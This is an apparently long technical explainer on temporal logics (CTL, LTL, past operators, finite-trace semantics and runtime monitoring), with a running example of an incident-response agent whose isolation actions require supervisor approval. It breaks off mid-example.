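Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time. Problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory, though known algorithms for the hardest of them take exponential time. Problems in EXPTIME can be solved in exponential time, and those in 2EXPTIME in doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. CTL is therefore easier than LTL for model checking but harder for satisfiability.

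CTL* contains LTL and much more, yet model checking for the two is in the same complexity class. Emerson and Lei (1985) showed why in *Modalities for Model Checking*, where they built a CTL* checker that uses an LTL checker as a subroutine. For example, to check the CTL* requirement A FG ¬isolate ∧ AG EF halt, the subroutine first finds the states from which some run satisfies F halt. The checker labels those states with a new proposition, say *can_halt*. The second half of the requirement then becomes AG can_halt, which the subroutine can also handle because only an LTL formula follows the quantifier. Each path quantifier requires one more call. Emerson and Lei concluded that there was no reason to use only linear time, because the full branching-time logic is essentially no harder to check.

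They argued that checking time depends on which linear-time formulas may follow a path quantifier. CTL is fast to check because it allows only one temporal operator there. Some longer combinations are also fast, but it isn't obvious which ones. For example, checking whether one run can contain each of n given actions at least once is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. If each action must instead occur infinitely often, the check takes only linear time.

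The second problem is easier because the order of the actions doesn't matter. A run that keeps returning to all n actions must eventually stay in a part of the model where every state can reach every other. The checker only has to find one such part that contains all the actions, since a run can circulate among them forever. Fairness conditions are built from "infinitely often", and Emerson and Lei used this to check CTL formulas under strong fairness in time still linear in the size of the model.

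### Vardi's case against CTL's advantage

By the 1990s, many researchers believed that LTL was better for writing specifications and CTL for checking them. In *Linear vs. Branching Time*, Vardi (1998) called CTL's computational advantage "perhaps illusory". He compared the two approaches on several tasks and found linear time no harder, and often easier.

One reason is that m measures the complete transition system, while engineers normally start from a much shorter program. Measured against the program's length, model checking is PSPACE-complete for both LTL and CTL. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (1999), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking*, showed that polynomial memory is enough even for CTL*, by exploring the model piece by piece instead of building all of it first.

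A larger difference appears with open systems, whose behaviour depends on an environment the designer doesn't control. The incident-response agent is open because its supervisor may or may not answer a request. An ordinary CTL checker treats the supervisor's consent as an available branch, so it may report that AG(confirm → EF approve) ("at every check, approval is still obtainable") is true. But a supervisor who never answers removes that branch. To be certain that the formula holds, the checker has to consider every environment, and each one produces a different tree.

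Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001) studied this problem for open systems in *Module checking*. It is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*. For LTL it is no harder than ordinary model checking, because an environment can only remove runs, and an LTL formula that is true of a system stays true when runs are removed. The same property prevents LTL from expressing AG EF halt.

Compositional reasoning, in which engineers check one component at a time under assumptions about the others, raises a similar difficulty. Suppose they want to verify that the agent closes every ticket if the supervisor eventually answers every request. In LTL, they check φ → ψ, where φ is the assumption and ψ the guarantee. The branching-time formula Aφ → Aψ has the wrong meaning, because it is true whenever the supervisor fails to answer a request on even one run, no matter what the agent does on the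 others.

Checking such pairs takes more computation than ordinary CTL checking. *An automata-theoretic approach to modular model checking* (2000) considers formulas that use only the quantifier A. For these formulas, the problem is PSPACE-complete in CTL, which removes CTL's advantage over LTL, and EXPSPACE-complete in CTL*, so it can require exponential memory. Vardi's algorithm for combining LTL assumptions with CTL guarantees takes linear time in the model and the guarantee but doubly exponential time in the assumption. If that factor were exactly 2^(2ⁿ) for an assumption of length n, it would be 65,536 at length 4 and over four billion at length 5.

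In 2001 Vardi also argued that engineers find CTL unintuitive and hard to use. For instance, AX AF close and AF AX close both look like correct translations of the LTL formula FX close, but only the first is.

He also argued that CTL fits poorly with simulation, which hardware engineers use when a design is too large to check completely. Simulation produces one run at a time. A run can violate an LTL formula, but it can't show which alternatives were available along the way.

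Counterexamples differ for the same reason. An LTL checker can always demonstrate a violation with one run, consisting of a finite beginning and a cycle that repeats forever. One run may not be enough to demonstrate a CTL violation. The run "confirm, approve" leads the faulty agent to a state from which it can't halt, but to see that halting is impossible there, an engineer has to examine every continuation. This model has only one, but a realistic model could have millions.

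### What remains of the advantage

Kupferman and colleagues found that, for open systems, existing tools give correct results, or need only easy adjustments, for the kinds of CTL formula people commonly use. These include formulas with only the quantifier A and formulas stating that something is always possible, such as AG EF halt. The high computational complexity of checking open systems applies to CTL in general.

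CTL also suits symbolic model checking, which represents large sets of states compactly instead of listing them one by one. Kupferman and Vardi explain that symbolic checkers repeatedly compute a set of states until it stops changing. The labelling procedure found the states where EF halt is true in the same way. LTL checkers can also use symbolic methods, but they must first add the automaton to the model.

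For a closed model and a formula that both logics can express, CTL still has the better worst-case bound. Vardi's strongest results concern open systems and compositional reasoning, so they matter most when checking an agent separately from its users and tools. LTL can't express requirements like AG EF halt, so faster checking can't be a reason to choose it for them.

### What hardware engineers chose

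CTL had early success in checking hardware. Emerson and Lei report that EMC, one of the first CTL checkers, found an error in a circuit from a well-known textbook on chip design and then verified a corrected version. Kenneth McMillan developed SMV, a symbolic checker, at Carnegie Mellon University, and by the late 1980s it was beginning to have an effect in industry.

Intel was one of the companies that then left CTL. According to Vardi, who helped design one of Intel's specification languages, the company tried model checking in 1990 and started a pilot project with SMV in 1992. By 1995 several design teams were using an internal checker based on SMV, but they found that CTL couldn't express enough, so Intel created its own linear-time language, FSL.

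When Intel began work on a replacement in 1997, Vardi suggested LTL. His colleagues rejected it because FSL could already express properties that LTL could not. For example, LTL can't express that p holds at every second step, whatever happens in between, because it can't track whether the number of steps so far is odd or even. Vardi then proposed extending LTL with automata or fixed points, but his colleagues objected that engineers would find these extensions too difficult.

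They settled on regular expressions, which many programmers already use to search text for patterns. In the resulting language, ForSpec, which Intel released in 2000, an engineer can write that a pattern of steps *triggers* a formula, meaning that the formula must hold at the last step of every match. This extends LTL enough to express "at every second step".

It also shortens many formulas that LTL can express. Eisner and Fisman, in *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, give an example about signals on a chip, and a similar rule for the agent would be "if the agent opens a ticket, checks the alert three to five times and gets approval, it isolates the machine at the next step". With ↦ for "triggers" and a dot for "followed by", the rule is

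G((open · confirm[*3..5] · approve) ↦ X isolate)

In plain LTL, it is

G(open → X(confirm → X(confirm → X(confirm → X((approve → X isolate) ∧ (confirm → X((approve → X isolate) ∧ (confirm → X(approve → X isolate)))))))))

Replacing "three to five" with "three to fifty" would change one number in the first version but add dozens of nested brackets to the second.

Around the same time, Accellera, an industry standards body, set out to choose a common property specification language, PSL, and received proposals from IBM, Intel, Motorola and Verisity. IBM's language, Sugar, was a branching-time language that had begun as a more readable notation for CTL. After what Vardi calls a fierce debate, Accellera chose Sugar as the base in 2003 but adopted the main features of ForSpec. PSL was therefore LTL with regular expressions and some features for hardware, plus an optional branching-time extension.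 It became an IEEE standard in October 2005, according to *A Practical Introduction to PSL*.

Vardi was on Intel's side of this debate, but Cindy Eisner and Dana Fisman, who worked on Sugar on the other side, describe the same outcome. They write that both PSL and the other main standard, SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA), follow the linear-time approach. Only PSL includes the optional extension based on CTL.

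In his 2025 lecture, *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi describes this history as one in which linear time won but LTL itself lost. He quotes a July 2009 email from Edmund Clarke, who had introduced CTL with Emerson: "I no longer want to be considered a proponent of Branching Time Logic." The lecture doesn't explain why Clarke changed his mind.

Vardi doesn't think the industrial languages should replace LTL in research. The abstract of an earlier version of the lecture, for SPIN 2021, describes them as not clean enough for theoretical study. He proposes linear dynamic logic (LDL), which keeps linear time and builds its temporal operators from regular expressions. For example, [true*]q means that q holds after any number of steps, the same as G q. LDL can express "at every second step", and its satisfiability problem is still PSPACE-complete.

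### Which tools accept which logic

Many model checkers support only one kind of logic, so the choice of tool can settle the question for a particular project:

| Tool | Specifications it accepts |
|---|---|
| Spin | LTL |
| TLC, the checker for TLA+ | linear-time formulas |
| Spot, a library for building checkers | LTL and the linear part of PSL |
| NuSMV and nuXmv | CTL and LTL |
| UPPAAL, for systems with clocks | a restricted form of CTL with time limits |
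| MCMAS, for multi-agent systems | CTL and ATL |
| PRISM and Storm, for probabilistic systems | PCTL and LTL |

UPPAAL doesn't allow nested path quantifiers, so it can check EF halt but not AG EF halt. NuSMV and nuXmv let an engineer choose the logic separately for each rule. *CaMeLoT*, which uses nuXmv, could therefore use CTL only for the template that needs it.

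## If past operators add no expressive power, why use them?

Past operators do not let LTL express any new requirement on a system's runs, but they can make a rule easier to read, and sometimes exponentially shorter, without moving model checking into a harder complexity class. In branching time, however, they make CTL more expressive and can make both CTL* and ATL harder to check.

### The same properties from the start of a run

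Kamp's 1968 theorem compares temporal logic with a first-order logic in which variables stand for steps of a trace and < means "earlier than". In this first-order logic, the approval rule is "for every step x where *isolate* is true, there is a step y ≤ x where *approve* is true". Rabinovich (2014) states in *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* that temporal formulas with "until" and "since" can express exactly the same conditions on a step as this first-order logic.

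In 1980 Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed that "until" is enough to express conditions that depend only on the current and later steps. Position 0 has no earlier steps, so every condition there is of this kind. Each LTL formula with past operators therefore has a future-only counterpart that is true at position 0 of exactly the same traces. According to Markey's *Past is for Free*, this is why researchers had studied past operators relatively little, and model checkers such as Spin did not accept them at the time.

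The result that past operators add no expressive power holds only for formulas judged at position 0. There, O *approve* is equivalent to *approve*, but X O *approve* is true if the approval comes at position 0 or 1, whereas X *approve* is true only if it comes at position 1. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, therefore distinguish initial equivalence, which requires two formulas to agree at position 0, from global equivalence, which requires them to agree at every position. Initial equivalence is enough for comparing two complete specifications, since a model checker judges both from the start of a run. Replacing one part of a larger formula is safe in general only if the old and new parts are globally equivalent.

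### Separating the past from the future

Gabbay's separation theorem can be used to remove past operators. Hodkinson and Reynolds explain in *Separation* that a logic has the separation property if every formula can be rewritten as a Boolean combination of formulas that each depend on only one of the past, the present or the future. LTL with past operators has this property, and the rewritten formula is equivalent to the original at every position. At position 0 the past parts then simplify: Yφ becomes false, Oφ becomes φ, and φ S ψ becomes ψ.

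Here is the method applied to G(isolate → O approve):

1. Write "always" as "never not", and F as an "until". The rule becomes ¬(true U (isolate ∧ ¬O approve)).
2. Move the past operator out of the "until". At a step i, the part in brackets means that the agent isolates a machine at some step j ≥ i, with no approval up to j. That is the same as no approval up to i and none from i to j, so this part becomes ¬O approve ∧ (¬approve U (isolate ∧ ¬approve)).
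3. Apply the negation from step 1. The result is O approve ∨ ¬(¬approve U (isolate ∧ ¬approve)), which is separated and globally equivalent to the original rule.
4. Evaluate at position 0, where O approve is the same as *approve*. This gives approve ∨ ¬(¬approve U (isolate ∧ ¬approve)).
5. Drop the first *approve*. If there is an approval at position 0, the "until" is false anyway, because it requires ¬approve there.

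This leaves ¬(¬approve U (isolate ∧ ¬approve)), which means "no isolation comes before the first approval" and is equivalent to ¬isolate W approve. The formula in step 3 also shows why the past and future versions of the rule can differ in truth value later in a run. After an approval, O approve keeps the past version true, but the future version has no corresponding term.

The second step uses one of the rewrite rules in Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (1995), *A hierarchy of temporal logics with past*. Other rules deal with future operators inside past ones. For example, H(open → F close) means that every ticket opened so far has been closed since or will be. It depends on both directions at once, but it is globally equivalent to

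F close ∨ (¬open S close) ∨ H ¬open

If the agent closes a ticket now or later, every earlier opening is followed by a closing. Otherwise, the agent must have opened no ticket since the last closing, or none at all. Markey uses a formula with this pattern to show that the two kinds of equivalence can lead to different translations.

### A fresh approval for each isolation

Suppose the agent can isolate several machines in one run, and each isolation needs its own approval. With past operators the rule is

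G(isolate → Y(¬isolate S approve))

"Whenever the agent isolates a machine, there was an approval earlier, and no isolation between the two." With future operators it is

(¬isolate W approve) ∧ G(isolate → X(¬isolate W approve))

"There is no isolation before the first approval, and after each isolation there is no other until a new approval." The two are initially equivalent if the agent takes one action per step.

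On the trace approve, isolate, isolate, approve, isolate, halt, …, the second isolation reuses the first approval. The table shows the parts that each G requires to be true at every step.

| Position | Action | ¬isolate S approve | isolate → Y(¬isolate S approve) | isolate → X(¬isolate W approve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve | true | true | true |
| 1 | isolate | false | true | false |
| 2 | isolate | false | false | true |
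| 3 | approve | true | true | true |
| 4 | isolate | false | true | true |
| 5 | halt | false | true | true |

Both versions reject the trace, but the past version fails at position 2, where the agent breaks the rule. The future version fails at position 1, where the agent isolates a machine with a valid approval, because it attaches the condition on each isolation to the previous isolation. The first isolation has no previous one, so it needs a separate clause. If the writer forgets that clause, the formula allows the agent to isolate its first machine without approval. The past version is easier to read because it states the condition once, at the action it restricts.

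However, the past version is also easy to get wrong by leaving out the Y. The formula then becomes G(isolate → (¬isolate S approve)), which bans isolation altogether because ¬isolate is false at the step being checked. The X in the future version prevents the same mistake.

The difference in readability grows when a precondition has several stages. If the approval must itself follow a check of the alert, the past version is

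G(isolate → O(approve ∧ O confirm))

and the future version is

¬isolate W (confirm ∧ (¬isolate W approve))

The future version has to repeat ¬isolate for each stage. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen make the same point with a formula that has two nested causes. The future form is also easy to get wrong. Their introduction translates "no problem without a cause" as ¬(¬cause U problem), and a footnote corrects this to ¬(¬cause U (problem ∧ ¬cause)), because the first version wrongly rejects a run where the problem and its cause occur at the same step.

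In *On Regular Temporal Logics with Past*, Dax, Klaedtke and Lange consider a precondition for a grant that is a sequence of events: a request starts and later ends without being cancelled in between. A past formula can describe that sequence directly. Their version in SVA, the hardware language, instead describes every sequence that does not yet contain a completed request, and forbids a grant after any of them. Working out such a complement is difficult in general and can make a regular expression exponentially longer.

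### A property with no short future version

Not counting brackets, the past version of the fresh-approval rule has 8 symbols and the future version has 13. For some other properties, the gap grows exponentially. Laroussinie and colleagues gave the first direct proof of the exponential gap, and later papers also cite a 2003 article by Markey for it.

Suppose the agent handles one alert at each step. The propositions p₁ to pₙ record n yes-or-no features of the alert, and p₀ is true if the agent isolates the machine. The specification requires the agent to repeat its first decision whenever a later alert has the same features as the first.

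A past formula can refer to the first step because that is the only step where "Y true" is false. Let *first* abbreviate ¬Y true. Then O(first ∧ p) means "p was true at the first step", and the requirement is

G([(p₁ ↔ O(first ∧ p₁)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ O(first ∧ pₙ))] → (p₀ ↔ O(first ∧ p₀)))

Each additional feature adds one more bracket, so the length grows in proportion to n.

A future formula has no way to refer back to the first step, so the obvious approach is to list every possible first step and what it requires of later ones. With one feature there are four cases:

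| First step | Requirement from then on |
|---|---|
| p₁ ∧ p₀ | G(p₁ → p₀) |
| p₁ ∧ ¬p₀ | G(p₁ → ¬p₀) |
| ¬p₁ ∧ p₀ | G(¬p₁ → p₀) |
| ¬p₁ ∧ ¬p₀ | G(¬p₁ → ¬p₀) |

Each further feature doubles the number of cases, so ten features need 2,048.

To show that no future-only formula for the requirement avoids this growth, let φ be any such formula. At a step i, φ depends only on the steps from i onwards, so it applies the requirement as if step i were the first. Gφ therefore requires any two alerts with the same features to get the same decision, not just pairs that include the first alert. This is a much stronger requirement, but Gφ is only one symbol longer than φ.

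An automaton that checks the stronger requirement has to store the decision for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of features, so it needs a separate state for each of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible tables of decisions. Suppose two runs go through all the combinations in the same order but differ in at least one decision, and each then repeats its own first pass forever. Both satisfy the requirement. If the automaton could accept both and be in the same state after the first pass, it would also accept the first pass of one run followed by the repetitions of the other, which violates the requirement because some decisions conflict.

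| Features | Combinations | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

An LTL formula of length m has an automaton with at most 2^O(m) states, so m must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ for the automaton to reach 2^(2ⁿ) states. Gφ must therefore be exponentially long in n, and so must φ.

The argument doesn't apply to the past formula, because O(first ∧ p) refers to the real first step wherever one evaluates it, so putting another G in front doesn't change the formula's meaning. Laroussinie and colleagues also show that the future formula must contain exponentially many different parts, so it would still be long even if each repeated part were written only once.

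Gabbay's direct translation of formulas with past operators into future-only formulas is non-elementary, which means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials in the length of the input formula limits the length of the output. But a translation that goes through automata has such a limit.

### The cost of checking past operators

Adding past operators to LTL leaves model checking and satisfiability PSPACE-complete. Each past subformula adds one yes-or-no value for the formula's automaton to track, just as a future subformula does, so the number of states is still at most exponential in the length of the formula. The automaton has to guess the value of a future subformula and verify it later, but it can compute the value of a past subformula from the previous step.

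Markey studied many restricted versions of LTL and found that adding the mirror image of an operator already in the language never raises the complexity. For example, deciding whether a model has a run that satisfies a formula is NP-complete when F is the only temporal operator, and remains NP-complete when its mirror image O is added. But adding S without its mirror image U makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

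Past operators complicate some algorithms. A model checker often represents an infinite run as a finite beginning followed by a repeating cycle. The first state of the cycle then has two possible predecessors, the end of the beginning and the end of the cycle. In the run *approve*, *confirm*, *confirm*, …, where the cycle is *confirm*, the formula Y *approve* (*approve* held in the previous state) is true at the first *confirm* and false at every later one. Markey solves this by writing out the cycle several times. The number of copies depends on how deeply the formula nests past operators, but the method still runs in polynomial time.

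Concern about implementation also influenced the hardware languages. Dax and colleagues report that PSL and SVA allow past operators only in a restricted form, a choice inherited from ForSpec, whose designers had argued that mixing past and future freely would be costly to implement. Dax and colleagues dispute this. For a formula of length n, they compare the worst-case number of automaton states:

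| Language | Order of growth |
|---|---|
| PSL or SVA, standard construction | 2^(2 · 2^(2n)) |
| The same with full past operators, their construction | 2^(3 · 2^(2n)) |

The exponent increases by half, which they consider a minor overhead, and model checking stays in the same complexity class, EXPSPACE.

### Forgetting the past from now on

Past operators refer to the entire run so far, which is sometimes too much. On the trace approve, close, open, isolate, halt, …, the agent relies on an approval from an earlier ticket. Someone might try to exclude this by applying the approval rule again after each opening:

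G(open → G(isolate → O approve))

But O still finds the old approval, so the trace satisfies the formula. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen introduced the operator N, "from now on", for such cases. Nφ is true at a step if φ would be true there with all earlier steps deleted. The trace violates

G(open → N G(isolate → O approve))

because only approvals from the latest opening onwards can now count. For a rule this simple, "since" would do the same job. N is more useful when a long rule has many past operators, because it restarts them all at once.

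N adds no expressive power to LTL. One can remove it by separating a formula into past and future parts, then simplifying the past parts as if they were evaluated at position 0. But N makes some formulas exponentially shorter, even compared with LTL with past operators. If ψ is the past formula for consistency with the first alert, then G N ψ treats each alert in turn as the first, so it requires the same decision for any two alerts with the same features. An equivalent formula without N must be exponentially long.

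Adding N makes model checking and satisfiability EXPSPACE-complete, which surprised Laroussinie and colleagues because N seemed such a small addition. Their automaton has to start a new copy of its bookkeeping at every step, with an empty history, while the older copies continue. The increase comes from the formula rather than the model. However, checking a single run that ends in a repeating cycle still takes only polynomial time.

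### Formulas on finite traces

On a finite trace, a pure-past formula can be evaluated at the last step, so it can specify a property of the whole trace without a future operator around it. The approval rule is then H(isolate → O approve). Pure-past formulas evaluated at the last step can express exactly the same properties as LTLf, which is LTL over finite traces, evaluated at the first step. However, *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) proves that each can be exponentially shorter than the other.

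Two examples, one for each direction, use a list of settings p₀ to pₙ that the agent can change as it works. Let *first* be ¬Y true, as before, and let *last* be ¬X true, which holds only at the last step of a finite trace.

| Property | Short formula | Needs exponential length in |
|---|---|---|
| At some later step, all settings are the same as at the first step | O(¬first ∧ (p₀ ↔ O(first ∧ p₀)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ O(first ∧ pₙ))) | LTLf |
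| At some earlier step, all settings were the same as at the last step | F(¬last ∧ (p₀ ↔ F(last ∧ p₀)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ F(last ∧ pₙ))) | pure-past formulas |

The proof for the first row resembles the one for alerts. If a short LTLf formula expressed the property, putting F in front would give a short formula for "some two steps have the same settings". An automaton for that formula needs doubly exponentially many states, because its states must record which combinations of settings have occurred.

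The property in the second row is the one in the first row with the trace reversed. Reversing a finite trace swaps its first and last steps, and it swaps past and future operators. A short pure-past formula for the second property would therefore give a short LTLf formula for the first, but no such formula exists. Neither style is shorter in general, so it helps to choose the one that can refer to whichever end of the trace the requirement mentions. Pure-past formulas also have an advantage in planning because they give smaller deterministic automata.

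The mirror argument doesn't work for infinite traces because they have no last step. Every safety property in LTL can be written as Gα, where α uses only past operators. *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) shows that this form can be exponentially shorter than future-only safety formulas, which apply negation only to propositions and don't use U. Whether the future-only form can also be exponentially shorter than Gα is an open question.

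They conjecture that it can, based on properties that are the opposite of safety properties, where a finite part of the run is enough to show success. Suppose that at some point n checks must all be running, and each must continue until its result arrives. With pᵢ for "check i is running" and qᵢ for "the result of check i arrives", the future formula is

F((p₁ U q₁) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ U qₙ))

The results can arrive in any order. The only known formula of the form Fα, with α pure past, lists every order, so three checks need 6 cases and ten need 3,628,800. Nobody has proved that a shorter one is impossible. For languages without "until" and "since", however, *Succinctness of Cosafety Fragments of LTL via Combinatorial Proof Systems (extended version)* (2024) proves that some future formulas need exponentially long past versions. Counting automaton states cannot prove this result, so the paper uses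 a method based on the structure of the formulas.

### What "past" means in branching time

In a tree of possible continuations, the past could be a single history or several. *Once and for all*, by Kupferman, Pnueli and Vardi, studies both views, which differ at the agent's state *close*. If the past is linear, we evaluate a formula at a node of the computation tree, so O approve is true at the *close* nodes below an isolation and false at the other *close* nodes. If the past can branch, we evaluate a formula at the state itself, where it is true that *some* way of reaching *close* includes an approval but false that *every* way does.

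A branching past would suit an investigator who can see the agent's current state but has lost the log. For specifying behaviour, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen prefer a single history, because a rule about approval concerns what happened in this run, not what might have led to the same state. With a single history, bisimilar systems also still satisfy the same formulas when one adds past operators to CTL*, whereas they may not if the past can branch.

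Even with a single history, one must decide how much of it a path quantifier keeps. Consider

AG(approve → AF(halt ∧ O confirm))

On the original agent, every approval follows a check of the alert and leads to *halt*. If O can look back over the whole history, O confirm is true at *halt* and the formula is true. If the history restarts at each path quantifier, O can look back only as far as the approval, where AF begins. The check came before that, so the formula is false. *Results on Alternating-Time Temporal Logics with Linear Past* (Bozzelli, Murano and Sorrentino, 2018) calls the first view "memoryful" and the second "local". The local view has the same effect as putting N before every path quantifier.

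Under either view, CTL* with past operators has the same expressive power as plain CTL* for formulas judged at the root. Under the memoryful view, however, adding past operators raises the complexity of model checking from PSPACE-complete to EXPSPACE-complete. A CTL* checker can normally label each state with the formulas true there, but under this view those formulas can depend on how the run reached the state. Bozzelli shows in *The Complexity of CTL∗ + Linear Past* that the problem is this hard even for formulas that use only the quantifier A. Under the local view, model checking remains in PSPACE.

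CTL does gain expressive power from a memoryful past, as the property "the agent checks twice in a row" showed, but not enough to match CTL*. Without past operators, CTL needs the quantifier E to express some linear-time properties. *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL* proves that CTL with past needs only A for any LTL property it can express.

A formula of CTL with past can even be exponentially shorter than any equivalent formula of CTL*, although CTL* is more expressive. Putting an A in front of the formula for consistency with the first alert gives a formula of CTL with past. If this had a short equivalent in CTL*, deleting the path quantifiers from that equivalent would give a short LTL formula that agrees with the original on every system with only one run, but no short LTL formula expresses this requirement. Bozzelli and colleagues prove the same succinctness result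 for ATL, the logic of strategies, where adding past operators raises the complexity of model checking from polynomial time to EXPTIME-complete.

The extra expressive power of CTL with past comes from Y and S. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen prove that adding only O, or O and N, leaves CTL exactly as expressive as before, and they give an algorithm that removes both operators. It turns AG(isolate → O approve) into a formula that an ordinary CTL checker accepts. A formula with Y or S may have a CTL equivalent too. The fresh-approval rule is one example:

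A[¬isolate W approve] ∧ AG(isolate → AX A[¬isolate W approve])

Translating past operators away can make a formula much longer, even when O is the only one used. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen believe that any CTL formula equivalent to EF(O a₁ ∧ … ∧ O aₙ), "the agent can reach a point by which it has done all n actions", has length at least n!, because it has to cover the possible orders of the actions. But in a case study of a lift, their program translated all the formulas quickly, probably because the formulas nested few temporal operators.

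## How does a formula judge a run that is unfinished?

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but every log is finite. Suppose the log of the incident-response agent breaks off after four steps:

open, confirm, approve, isolate

The ticket is still open. Does the log violate G(open → F close), "whenever the agent opens a ticket, it eventually closes one"? The answer depends on how one reads the log:

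- As a complete run, it violates the rule, because the agent never closes the ticket. LTLf, which is LTL over finite traces, gives this answer.
- As the beginning of a longer run, it leaves the matter undecided. The next action may be *close*, or the agent may never close the ticket.
- A past formula makes no assumption about what comes next. At each step one can ask whether a ticket is open now, which is the formula ¬close S open. It is true at all four steps.

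The table adds two more steps to the log and gives each answer as it would stand after every step.

| Position | Action | LTLf, if the run ended here | If the run continues | ¬close S open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | violated | undecided | true |
| 1 | confirm | violated | undecided | true |
| 2 | approve | violated | undecided | true |
| 3 | isolate | violated | undecided | true |
| 4 | close | satisfied | undecided | false |
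| 5 | halt | satisfied | undecided | false |

The LTLf column is the opposite of the last column because, under LTLf, a finite run satisfies the rule exactly when no ticket is open at its last step. LTLf suits an agent that has halted or used up a fixed budget of steps. For an agent that is still working, LTLf would report a violation as soon as the agent opened a ticket.

### Judging a complete run

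LTLf keeps the truth conditions of LTL but considers only the positions in the trace. The last step has no next step, so LTLf has two versions of "next", which Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) define in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*. The strong version, Xφ, requires a next step, so it is false at the last step. The weak version, X_w φ, is true at the last step whatever φ is. The two versions agree on infinite traces.

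The wrong version of X can make a harmless log count as a violation. The rule "never isolate at two steps in a row" is G(isolate → X ¬isolate) in LTL. If a finite log ends with its only isolation, the strong X ¬isolate is false there because no next step exists, so the log violates the rule. The log satisfies the weak version, G(isolate → X_w ¬isolate), as intended. If the agent must close the ticket straight after an isolation, the strong version is usually right, because a run that ends with the isolation ends before the agent has closed the ticket.

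GF p ("infinitely often p") and FG p ("from some point on, always p") also change their meaning. On a finite trace, both mean "p is true at the last step":

- GF p requires F p at every step, including the last. At the last step, F p can only be true if p is true there. Conversely, if p is true at the last step, F p is true at every step before it.
- FG p requires a step from which p stays true to the end, so p must be true at the last step. Conversely, if p is true at the last step, that step itself is a point from which p stays true.

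This makes it risky to copy a formula with a fairness assumption from an LTL tool into an LTLf tool. On infinite traces, the formula

(GF confirm → GF close) → G(open → F close)

excuses only an agent that checks its alert forever. On the finite trace open, confirm, confirm, the assumption in brackets now means "if the last step is *confirm*, the last step is *close*". That is false, so the whole formula is true, and a run that ended with an open ticket passes.

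### Judging the beginning of a longer run

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) object to any use of LTLf for monitoring, because it treats a finite trace as complete, while a monitor sees only a finite part of an infinite behaviour. The objection holds for an agent that is still running and for a log that breaks off. It has less force for evaluations of AI agents, where most runs end and the evaluator wants to know what the agent had achieved by then.

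For runs that continue, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts. Given the steps so far, an LTL formula is

- *true* if every infinite continuation satisfies it,
- *false* if no infinite continuation satisfies it,
- *inconclusive* otherwise.

They argue that two verdicts would mislead. Take ¬isolate W approve, "no isolation until an approval". LTLf gives "satisfied" for both of these logs:

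1. open, confirm
2. open, confirm, approve

The three-valued verdict on the shorter log is "inconclusive", because the agent may still break the rule. The verdict on the longer log is "true", because nothing the agent does afterwards can break the rule, so a monitor could stop checking it after the approval.

A verdict of "true" or "false" is permanent because it holds for every possible continuation of the run. It comes at the earliest step where the log is enough to determine it. In the literature, the steps so far are called a *good prefix* if the verdict is "true" and a *bad prefix* if it is "false". An *ugly prefix* is one after which no continuation can produce either verdict.

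A formula is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes, so that a verdict always remains possible. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, classifies several common patterns. In terms of the agent, and with no knowledge of how the agent works, they come out as follows:

| Formula | Can the verdict be "false"? | Can it be "true"? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬isolate | yes | no | yes |
| F close | no | yes | yes |
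| ¬isolate U approve | yes | yes | yes |
| GF confirm | no | no | no |
| FG ¬isolate | no | no | no |

The ticket rule G(open → F close) belongs with the last two. After any unfinished run, the agent could still satisfy the rule by closing every ticket or violate it by opening one and never closing it. A three-valued monitor for this rule would therefore always report "inconclusive".

Knowledge of the system can help, because Bollig's general definition considers only the continuations that a model of the system allows. The original agent opens one ticket and halts after closing it, so its model rules out a second ticket, and the verdict on the ticket rule becomes "true" at *close*. That verdict is only as reliable as the model. Even with the model, a run in which the agent checks its alert forever never gets a verdict.

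Three-valued verdicts are awkward to compute because the verdict on a formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. Before the agent has done anything, the parts of both these formulas are inconclusive:

- F isolate ∨ G ¬isolate
- F isolate ∨ F approve

Yet the upper formula is true, since the agent either isolates a machine at some point or never does, while the lower one is inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues concluded from examples like this that no definition could build up a formula's verdict from its parts. Amjad and colleagues found one that gives each formula two sets of traces instead of a single verdict. One set holds the traces that establish the formula and the other holds those that refute it, including finite prefixes that already settle the matter. The set that establishes an "or" combines the sets for its two parts and adds every prefix whose infinite continuations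 all lie in the combined set. The proof assistant Isabelle has checked their proofs.

### Monitoring the past

Past formulas avoid this difficulty because everything they refer to has already happened. Their value at a step follows from the values of their parts at that step and the one before. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, used this to generate monitors for NASA software. Their method turns a formula into a short program that keeps one bit, true or false, for each subformula and updates the bits at every step:

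| Formula | Value at the first step | Value at each later step |
|---|---|---|
| Yφ | false | old value of φ |
| Oφ | φ | φ ∨ old value of Oφ |
| Hφ | φ | φ ∧ old value of Hφ |
| φ S ψ | ψ | ψ ∨ (φ ∧ old value of φ S ψ) |

The last row is the update rule for history variables, applied here to a real run instead of a model.

Suppose the agent handles several alerts in one run, and each isolation needs an approval that followed a check, both for the current ticket. The condition at each step is

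isolate → (¬close S (approve ∧ (¬close S confirm)))

Let *checked* stand for the inner "since" and *valid* for the outer one. Both start as false. At every step the monitor works from the inside out:

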